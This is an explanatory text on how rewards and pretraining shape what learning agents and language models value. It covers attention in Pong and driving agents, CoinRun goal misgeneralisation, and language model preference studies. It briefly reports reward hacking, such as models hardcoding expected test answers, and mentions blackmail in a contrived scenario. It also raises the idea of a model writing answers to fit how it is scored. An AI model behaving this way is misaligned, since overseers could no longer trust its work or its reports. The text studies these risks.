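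Learned rules may depend as much as learned rewards do on the environments in which they were selected. The search that found DiscoRL's rule used agents that learned alone. When two agents learn to cooperate, each one's learning changes the situation the other has to learn about, and a search with single agents does not include this difficulty.

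## What reward teaches game-playing and driving agents to look at

In the experiments with coloured circles, people kept noticing colours that had once earned them money. An artificial agent's reward also affects which parts of a scene it relies on, and researchers can track this by inspecting its neural network during training. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this with modified versions of Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other.

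### Measuring attention in Pong

The agents saw the game only as pixels. To measure their attention, the researchers made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Their main method starts with the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to a third, they receive 75% and 25% of its share. Once every pixel had a share, the researchers added up the shares of each object's pixels, such as those of a ball or paddle, and averaged the results over 50 images.

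They tracked ten agents during training in each of three versions of the game:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | None |
| Distractor | Same as baseline | No reward or penalty |
| Dual | Same as baseline | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

In all three versions, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own. They began attending to their own paddle at about the time their play improved. This timing makes sense because an agent can hardly aim without knowing where its paddle is, but it doesn't show that attending to the paddle caused the improvement.

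The researchers also measured attention in 50 fully trained agents per version. Agents in the baseline and distractor versions attended more to the first ball than to anything else that moved, while those in the dual version favoured the second. This is probably because the second ball gave a reward on every hit, while the first gave one only when it got past an opponent that automatically followed it.

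### A ball that brought no reward

Agents in the distractor version still paid some attention to the second ball. To see whether this affected their play, the researchers gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents mostly hit the ball that had received more of their attention, but distractor agents sometimes went for the unrewarded one. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) had reported the same result with an earlier version of the measure, and concluded that these agents "had not learned to ignore" the second ball completely.

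Neither paper tests why, but the design of the game suggests two reasons. First, hitting the second ball brings no penalty unless it makes the agent miss the first, so the reward only weakly discourages it. Second, the balls were hard to tell apart. They moved by the same rules in this version. One was light grey and the other yellow, but the agents saw the game in greyscale, and the usual conversion gives the two balls brightnesses of 236 and about 226 out of 255. An agent that learned to follow one ball would tend to follow the other too. Consistent with this, the agents' attention did not clearly distinguish between similar-looking objects early in training.

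When the researchers swapped the colours of the balls and trained new agents, the overall pattern of attention stayed the same, so the preference for the rewarded ball did not come from a built-in bias towards one colour.

### Driving agents with different rewards

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared simulated driving agents with the same network design, training data and random starting point. Only their rewards differed:

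- basic reward = −1 for each collision, departure from the road or run red light
- minimal reward = basic reward + 0.2 for progress − 0.2 for leaving the planned route
- complete reward = minimal reward + 0.2 for comfort − 0.1 for speeding − 0.2 × max(0, 1 − T/1.5)

T is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another if both kept their current speed and direction. The last penalty is zero when T is 1.5 seconds or more, and rises to 0.1 when T is 0.75 seconds.

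These agents' networks contain an explicit attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each of the 280 pieces of information the network receives about the scene at each moment. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each piece contributes to a compressed summary, which the rest of the network uses. The researchers added up the weights for each type of input and averaged these totals over 50 scenarios from real traffic.

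| Type of input | Share of the 280 inputs | Attention with minimal reward | Attention with complete reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 4% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road layout | 71% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | 14% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The agent with the complete reward gave the planned route half as much attention. Of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost, the road layout gained 9.4 and other road users gained only 1.4, even though the complete reward penalized near-collisions. The complete reward also added terms for comfort and speeding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the near-collision penalty.

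The agent with the basic reward, which included no incentive to follow a route, gave the route only 7.1% of its attention. This fits the idea that agents attend to what their reward makes useful, but the figure comes from just three scenarios, and the agent crashed in two of them.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also compared the agents when there was little risk of a collision. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, the agent with the complete reward attended more to other road users than the agent with the minimal reward. The researchers think this is because the collision penalty taught the agent to keep watching other vehicles even when it was safe. In the other ten scenarios, the difference was absent or reversed.

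In 16 scenarios, the agent with the complete reward clearly attended more to other road users as the risk of collision rose. In five of these, the agent with the minimal reward tended to attend to them less as the risk rose. In one scenario, the correlation between risk and attention was +0.61 for the first agent and −0.39 for the second. In another, the figures were +0.62 and −0.08, though −0.08 is close to no correlation. The researchers suggest that the agent with the minimal reward looked at the road for a way around the danger.

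They conclude that the reward must have caused these reversals, because everything else was the same. That conclusion is too strong. The agents drove differently, so they soon faced different situations within the same scenario. The attention results also come from only one trained agent per reward, and training involves enough chance that two agents with the same reward might differ too. Training several agents per reward would show how large such differences usually are.

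### Why attention need not cause behaviour

An attention weight measures how much of an input enters the summary, but not what the input contains or how later layers use it. Suppose the route has a weight of 0.9 and a signal of 0.1, while a nearby car has a weight of 0.1 and a signal of 5. The route then contributes 0.09 to the summary and the car 0.5, even though the route received nine times as much attention. Later layers might also ignore the car's contribution. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights often did not match other measures of an input's importance. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore claim only that reward changes how the agents distribute attention, not that attention explains their decisions.

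Saliency maps trace influence all the way to the output, but the result depends partly on the method. Beylier and colleagues repeated their Pong measurements with three other methods. All four methods gave the same result for which ball the agents favoured, but the other three assigned more than 60% of the saliency to the background. An object's size also affects the result. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it received more attention even before training, so learning could not explain that increase.

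Researchers can also easily infer more about an agent's strategy than a saliency map shows. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used these maps to describe half-trained Space Invaders agents as "spraying bullets" without aiming. This may be right, but the maps alone cannot establish it. Beylier and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations experimentally.

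The best test of whether an agent relies on a feature is to change the feature and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Beylier and colleagues did this in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. By the end of training, agents that used two of the learning algorithms gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while agents that used two others gave about 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks removed nearly all of the first group's score at some points in training but barely affected the second group's. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which the agents hardly attended to, had no measurable effect on either group.

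A similar test would work for the driving agents. Researchers could show both agents the same recorded moment, move one car, and compare how much each agent's steering and braking changed with the effect of moving the planned route. Because both agents would see the same scenes, their different driving styles would no longer matter. Moving a car is better than deleting it, since an agent might react to an incomplete scene just because it looks unfamiliar. In Pong, researchers could shift the unrewarded ball in a single frame and check whether the agent moved its paddle differently.

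### The coin at the end of the level

Even when researchers know which object brings the reward, they may be wrong about what an agent has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

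The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie on its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The small difference might reflect a slight tendency to seek the coin, or just greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

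Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates value during training. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level than to earlier ones, but whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Saliency maps still highlighted the coin as well as the end wall, which shows why such maps need testing.

The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that chose moves had apparently learned to go right, rather than to go to the positions the critic rated highest. This is possible because the critic helps to train the agent but does not choose its moves.

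### Two features that predict the same reward

These agents could not learn from reward whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level, because both led to the same reward in every training level. A simple version of the learning equation illustrates this. Suppose the value of a scene is the sum of the values of its features, and the coin and the end wall always appear together just before a reward of 1. Let the step size be 0.3 for the wall, because it is large and easy to detect, and 0.1 for the coin.

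In the first level the prediction error is 1, so the wall's value rises to 0.3 and the coin's to 0.1. The error in the second level is 0.6, which raises the values to 0.48 and 0.16. They eventually settle at 0.75 and 0.25, where together they predict the reward perfectly and learning stops. The wall ends up with three times the value of the coin, although it never brought any reward itself. Different step sizes would divide the value differently, and the values would still predict the reward equally well.

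Garcia and Koelling's rats faced a similar ambiguity, because flavour, light and noise all came before their illness. An apparently innate bias led them to avoid the flavour. In a neural network, the corresponding bias comes from its design and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour features that are simpler to detect or more frequent than the reward itself.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The keys had presumably gained value because they led to reward, and the agent kept pursuing them even when it had more than enough.

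The usual remedy is to separate the features during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

Beylier and colleagues describe a related case, in which a simulated arm had to press the correct one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in the same places, the agent could rely on sensing the position of its arm. Agents whose buttons moved during training attended to the buttons significantly more. But they were also much worse at the task, so the difference in attention may partly reflect how well each group had learned it.

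### Finding the situations that separate two goals

Designers can deliberately separate two features only if they know an agent might confuse them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic method. Its example is a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner.

Suppose the score in each maze is between 0 and 1, and training stops once the mouse's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is outside the corner in only one maze in 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it counts as fully trained even if it never gets cheese anywhere else. The paper proves a general version of this result.

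The proposed solution uses regret, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the mouse's score. A second program selects mazes where the mouse's regret is high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when it isn't, so the program keeps giving it mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the mouse's largest regret across all the mazes to within 0.01 of the lowest achievable level, its average score will be within 0.01 of the best possible for any mixture of those mazes.

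Real training methods only approximate this ideal. In the paper's experiments, existing regret-based methods led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly selected mazes, but did not always prevent it. The approach also assumes that the program can create the situations that matter and that the reward is correct in them. It could not protect an agent from a situation the program cannot create, just as Metoyer's search could not prepare agents for a reset button that no candidate had encountered.

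### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's preferences can also depend on what it learned to pursue earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. They tested 108 of these agents with every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that were new to the agents.

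The agents' choices were consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate them. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. But Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more may therefore depend on the particular shapes and colours. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross influenced choices most and black least.

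Features that agents learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even when the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The equation for the coin and the wall helps explain why the new feature gained less. If red is already worth 1 when an agent first meets a red cross, the prediction error is zero and the cross gains no value. Psychologists call the same effect in animals "blocking". The agents showed only partial blocking, since the new feature still gained some value.

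An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross can therefore end up with different preferences from one trained in the reverse order. Brown and Young built a model with a few adjustable numbers that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including types of history they had not used to fit it. They studied only small mazes with simple objects, but they hope the work will help explain larger systems that also go through several stages of training, such as language models.

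## Language model values before and after fine-tuning

The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. By the end, the network can continue a story or an argument in many voices, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

Developers then fine-tune the language model, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers to requests. The next stage, preference training, often uses reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In the usual formula, if one answer scores one point higher than the other, there is a 73% chance that people prefer it, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The language model then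 writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers measure a model's values by what it writes or chooses, which doesn't show whether it feels anything. Pretraining is a plausible counterpart of innate value because it happens before anyone trains the model to behave in a particular way. If it is one, models with different pretraining should differ in their values even after identical fine-tuning.

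### Love and freedom

A reward model is meant to reflect the people whose choices it learned from, but developers usually build it from a language model that already represents the meaning of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model also keeps some of the language model's values. They studied ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

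The researchers used 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The researchers then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success") or communion (relationships with others, as in "friends").

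When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was one of degree, because the ten top-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words on average for both groups. The averages were five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama.

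The same split appeared in the language models themselves, both before and after fine-tuning. To find the words on which two models differed most, Christian and colleagues used this score:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word as its answer, and q is the probability that Llama does. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the score is about 0.63. If p is 0.000001 and q is 0.0001, Llama is 100 times as likely as Gemma to give the word, but the score is only about 0.0002 because neither model is likely to give it. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second-lowest score, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

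Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, starting from a small Llama or Gemma model. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, but a gap remained after 100,000 pairs when they used a third family of models, Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

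Pretraining can also affect the final language model directly. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result under this penalty is:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "love" 75% of the time and "freedom" 25%, and "freedom" earns one more point of reward. If β is 1, the model will still answer "love" 52% of the time. A reward model with no inherited bias would therefore not remove the language model's own.

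One-word answers to abstract questions are very different from advice about a job or a marriage. Still, the experiments with identical training data are good evidence that a reward model's scores depend on more than the preferences people expressed.

### Opinions that form early in fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through the later stages of training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times at many points during training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. In a sample of 100 answers, its judgements agreed with the researchers' 92% of the time.

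The study began with four pretrained Llama and Qwen models and two sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic.

The models' answers came to resemble their training examples. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only one point and of a supportive answer by 15. These datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was a side effect.

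Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. This fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. But on climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and by 27 with SimPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a reward model.

The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style, so they contained little information about which opinion to hold. To test the effect of a clearer difference, the researchers created two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When training favoured the supportive answers, the probability that a Llama model supported immigration rose by 53 percentage points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, neither of which needs a reward model. It did not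 change with PPO, probably because PPO penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from the developer's own models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. To the researchers' surprise, the two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful requests and cheating on a programming task. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions.

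Developers often take examples from other models, whose own preference training may have shaped them, so people did not necessarily write Gemini's values into the examples. For instance, WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, so a model that imitates them may acquire the results of GPT-3.5's later training. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out bad examples often works surprisingly poorly. The persistent traits it examines include negative emotion, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

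Bhatia and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of pretraining, so their findings do not contradict those about reward models. Perhaps supervised fine-tuning sets a model's position on questions that its examples cover, while biases from pretraining remain where the examples offer little guidance.

### Testing whether preferences are consistent

If a model supports immigration in one answer and opposes it in the next, it would be misleading to describe either position as its value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences across 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two events, presented each pair in both orders, and required the models to reply with only "A" or "B".

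They then gave each event an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. These predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

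Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that the model valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They also found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested this is because the models' pretraining texts overlap.

The preferences a language model expresses can depend on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale. The model favoured some countries when the scale had no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was included. They also tested five models on survey questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than human responses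 typically differ between countries.

GPT-4o may still value some lives more than others despite its neutral answers. Fine-tuning might have taught it to answer neutrally whenever possible, leaving a bias that appears only when it has to choose. Still, a bias that disappears when the model can decline to choose is weak evidence of how it would act in most real situations.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested consistency while keeping the form of the question the same. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' events and created three worse and three better versions of each. A model then compared each of the seven versions with each of 30 other events, 20 times per pair. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

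On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step series passed, although models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with reasoning turned off, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

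The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. This leniency may partly explain why Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of series with a clear upward trend, 58%. It could also explain some of the apparent benefit of reasoning.

The pretrained version of the language model GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time and a fine-tuned version passed 79.5% of the time, so fine-tuning may make preferences much more orderly. However, the researchers scored the pretrained model by its probabilities rather than its answers, which could have made small dips more common.

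### Preferences that do not motivate

The salt-starved rats acted on their new preference by approaching the lever. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a language model's measured preferences also affect what it does. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used to calculate them.

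The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without being told which outcome was at stake. The researchers also varied other parts of the instructions.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
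|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do well, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since they did when asked to try harder, and the harmful outcomes affected their work, so they did not simply ignore the prize. But their own rankings made no detectable difference. They may have treated the competition as fiction, although the harmful outcomes were equally fictional.

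Mazeika and colleagues had reported a stronger connection between preferences and behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still choices between outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that such choices may not predict how hard a model works to achieve an outcome.

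### Pretraining compared with evolution

Pretraining resembles evolution in that it happens before the learning we want to explain and affects its outcome. Both are too long and complicated for anyone to predict every preference they will produce. The reward models show that a starting bias can survive new experience, much as a newly hatched chick's attraction to hens survives training with a red box.

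But pretraining is learning, so the preferences it produces are not innate in the sense used so far. A language model is trained on many sentences about love and freedom, written by people who had learned to value them. Its preference for these words is therefore more like one a child picks up from a culture than a newborn's liking for sugar. Before pretraining, the model's weights are random, and it has no consistent preference for either word.

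Evolution also passes on much less information than pretraining does. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 0.75 gigabytes. The small Llama model in the reward-model experiments has about three billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The genome has to describe a whole body as well, and it cannot specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. It relies on compact instructions, such as those for building a tongue whose response to sugar is rewarding, whereas pretraining sets every weight directly. The network's design and learning rule, which exist before training, would be a closer counterpart of the genome than the pretrained weights.

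Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose instead that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This fits how quickly supervised fine-tuning changed opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, since the model would already be able to write as someone neutral or supportive. On this account, pretraining provides a range of possible values more than a fixed set of inherited ones. A discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* raises the question of whether models will remain as character-like when developers use much more reinforcement learning.

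### Training reward compared with innate reward

The score from a reward model is arguably a closer counterpart of innate reward, because it drives the language model's learning and the language model does not learn it. A reward model that stays fixed during training resembles the evaluation network that Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited.

The similarity holds only during training. A rat keeps tasting sugar throughout its life, and a cue that no longer leads to sugar loses its value. A language model in use normally receives no score and its weights no longer change, so its habits do not fade for lack of reward. DPO and SimPO do not use a separate reward signal even during training.

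In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained with reward need not want reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred the reward signal alone to a pizza that brought no reward.

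Turner's argument concerns methods such as PPO that adjust behaviour directly, without planning ahead. In the simplest of them, each answer changes the model as follows:

change in weights = α × reward × direction that makes the answer more likely

A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The reward only strengthens whatever produced the answer, so the model does not have to represent the reward as a goal, or represent it at all. The model could come to pursue the task or something that happened to coincide with it in training, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction in humans, but people use contraception.

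One reply is that many learning systems do plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer known as Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. For example, AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win, which is what its training rewarded. Turner accepts this point by limiting his claim to methods without planning, but that limit makes his conclusion less reassuring if future systems plan more.

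Another difficulty is that some models cheat, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner distinguishes this from seeking reward for its own sake, because the model has found an unintended way to do the task. Yet his definition depends only on what an agent reliably chooses, and the agent need not represent reward at all. A model that consistently preferred a rewarded cheat to an unrewarded solution would seem to meet that definition.

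A language model may also be more likely than a simple game-playing agent to make reward its goal, because its training text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning. If it worked out how its answers were scored and wrote them accordingly, it could earn more reward, and training would strengthen that reasoning. Turner's argument shows only that this is not inevitable. To test whether it happens, researchers could give a trained model tasks where it can tell that the scoring is wrong, and see whether it does what the user asked or what scores highest. The scoring errors would need to be of kinds that were absent from training, since otherwise the model might just be repeating a habit.

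## Bodily needs as a source of reward

When a reward model scores a language model's answers, the developers know where the score comes from because they built the reward model. Animals receive no score from the world and have no obvious sense organ for reward, so they must work out how good something is from what they sense, such as the sight, smell and taste of an apple. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) calls this the "reward paradox".

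Singh and colleagues moved the source of reward inside the organism, but that leaves open how the organism computes it. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is full, but also to someone who is nervous before an exam or is a vegetarian. A meal also stays in the body and changes what the animal needs next, unlike points in a video game, which usually disappear once a program has learned from them.

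### Reward as a reduction in need

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, which arise when the body lacks something such as food or warmth. His drive reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned the idea into a formula that a learning agent can use.

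The agent has an internal state, which is a list of levels such as its food and water. Each level has a setpoint, the level that the agent acts to restore. The drive, D, is the distance between the internal state and the setpoints, and reward is the fall in drive, as it was for Metoyer's agents. With two needs, the simplest version is:

D = √[(food setpoint − food)² + (water setpoint − water)²]

reward = D before − D after

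Suppose both setpoints are 10, and an animal has 4 units of food and 9 of water. The distance is √(6² + 1²), or 6.08. One unit of food cuts it to 5.10, a reward of 0.98. One unit of water cuts it only to 6.00, a reward of 0.08. If the animal keeps eating and doesn't drink, both rewards change:

| Food level (water stays at 9) | Reward for one more unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|
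| 4 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | −0.41 | 1.00 |

Food loses value as the animal fills up, and beyond the setpoint it becomes a punishment. As the animal eats, water gains value, although the animal is no thirstier. A strong need also lowers the value of things that do not meet it. If the animal had started with 4 units of water instead of 9, its first unit of food would have been worth only 0.68. Keramati and Gutkin point out that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

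The simple version has a flaw. When food is the only shortage, every unit is worth exactly 1 until the animal reaches its setpoint, so a starving animal would value a mouthful no more than a slightly hungry one. But hungrier rats will work harder for food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula:

D = (Σ |setpoint − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Σ sums over the needs, and n and m set the shape of the curve. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortage. For an animal that is 6 units short, successive units of food are worth 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. This curve also makes the animal cautious, because two certain units are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 16 on average.

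### Staying close to the setpoint

An agent that seeks this reward also protects its body. For any route that ends at the setpoint, Keramati and Gutkin prove that:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

As in the temporal-difference equation, γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent cannot change its starting drive, so if γ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by staying closer to the setpoint. Suppose an agent with a drive of 6 can go straight to its setpoint or let the drive rise to 12 first. If γ is 1, the agent earns 6 by either route. If γ is 0.9, it still earns 6 by the direct route, but only −6 + 0.9 × 12 = 4.8 by the detour.

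Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards, but animals could have other reasons to prefer early rewards, such as the chance of dying before a later one arrives.

The theory can also explain why animals sometimes respond to a disturbance before it occurs. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned the same response because a small early rise in temperature prevented a larger drop later.

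Hull's theory could not easily explain this, because the rat moves away from its setpoint when it has no unmet need. Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience, the theory that Robinson and Berridge used to explain the salt lever, has a similar problem. In that theory, the pull of a cue depends on the body's present state, but the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears.

### Sweeteners, stomach tubes and exploration

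Drive reduction fell out of favour partly because animals seek things that meet no bodily need. Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no energy. Animals also keep eating after researchers put food directly into their stomachs, and food delivered this way is often not rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how a mouthful of food affects its body. It estimates the effect from taste, smell and texture, and the reward depends on this estimate, even though the actual change in its body depends on what the food contains.

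A 1969 experiment by David McFarland supports this distinction. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Animals in the first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst passed. Those in the second group never switched. But when McFarland delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount, whatever the proportion from each. Water therefore had to pass through the mouth to be rewarding, but not to satisfy thirst.

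On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the animal to overestimate how much energy it provides. This fits the finding that aspartame calms babies in pain while sugar delivered to the stomach does not. But the explanation only works if the animal keeps making this mistake. An animal that learns from experience what each taste provides should eventually lose interest in saccharin, whereas an innate link between sweetness and energy could persist however much saccharin the animal drinks.

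Eating on a full stomach is harder to explain, because another mouthful should be a punishment for an animal at its setpoint. Perhaps the body has not yet registered the food. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating differently, by adding a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, each mouthful provides one unit and T is 4, an animal at its setpoint gets a reward of 3 for the next mouthful and 1 for the one after that. A third would give a reward of −1, so the animal stops two units above its setpoint.

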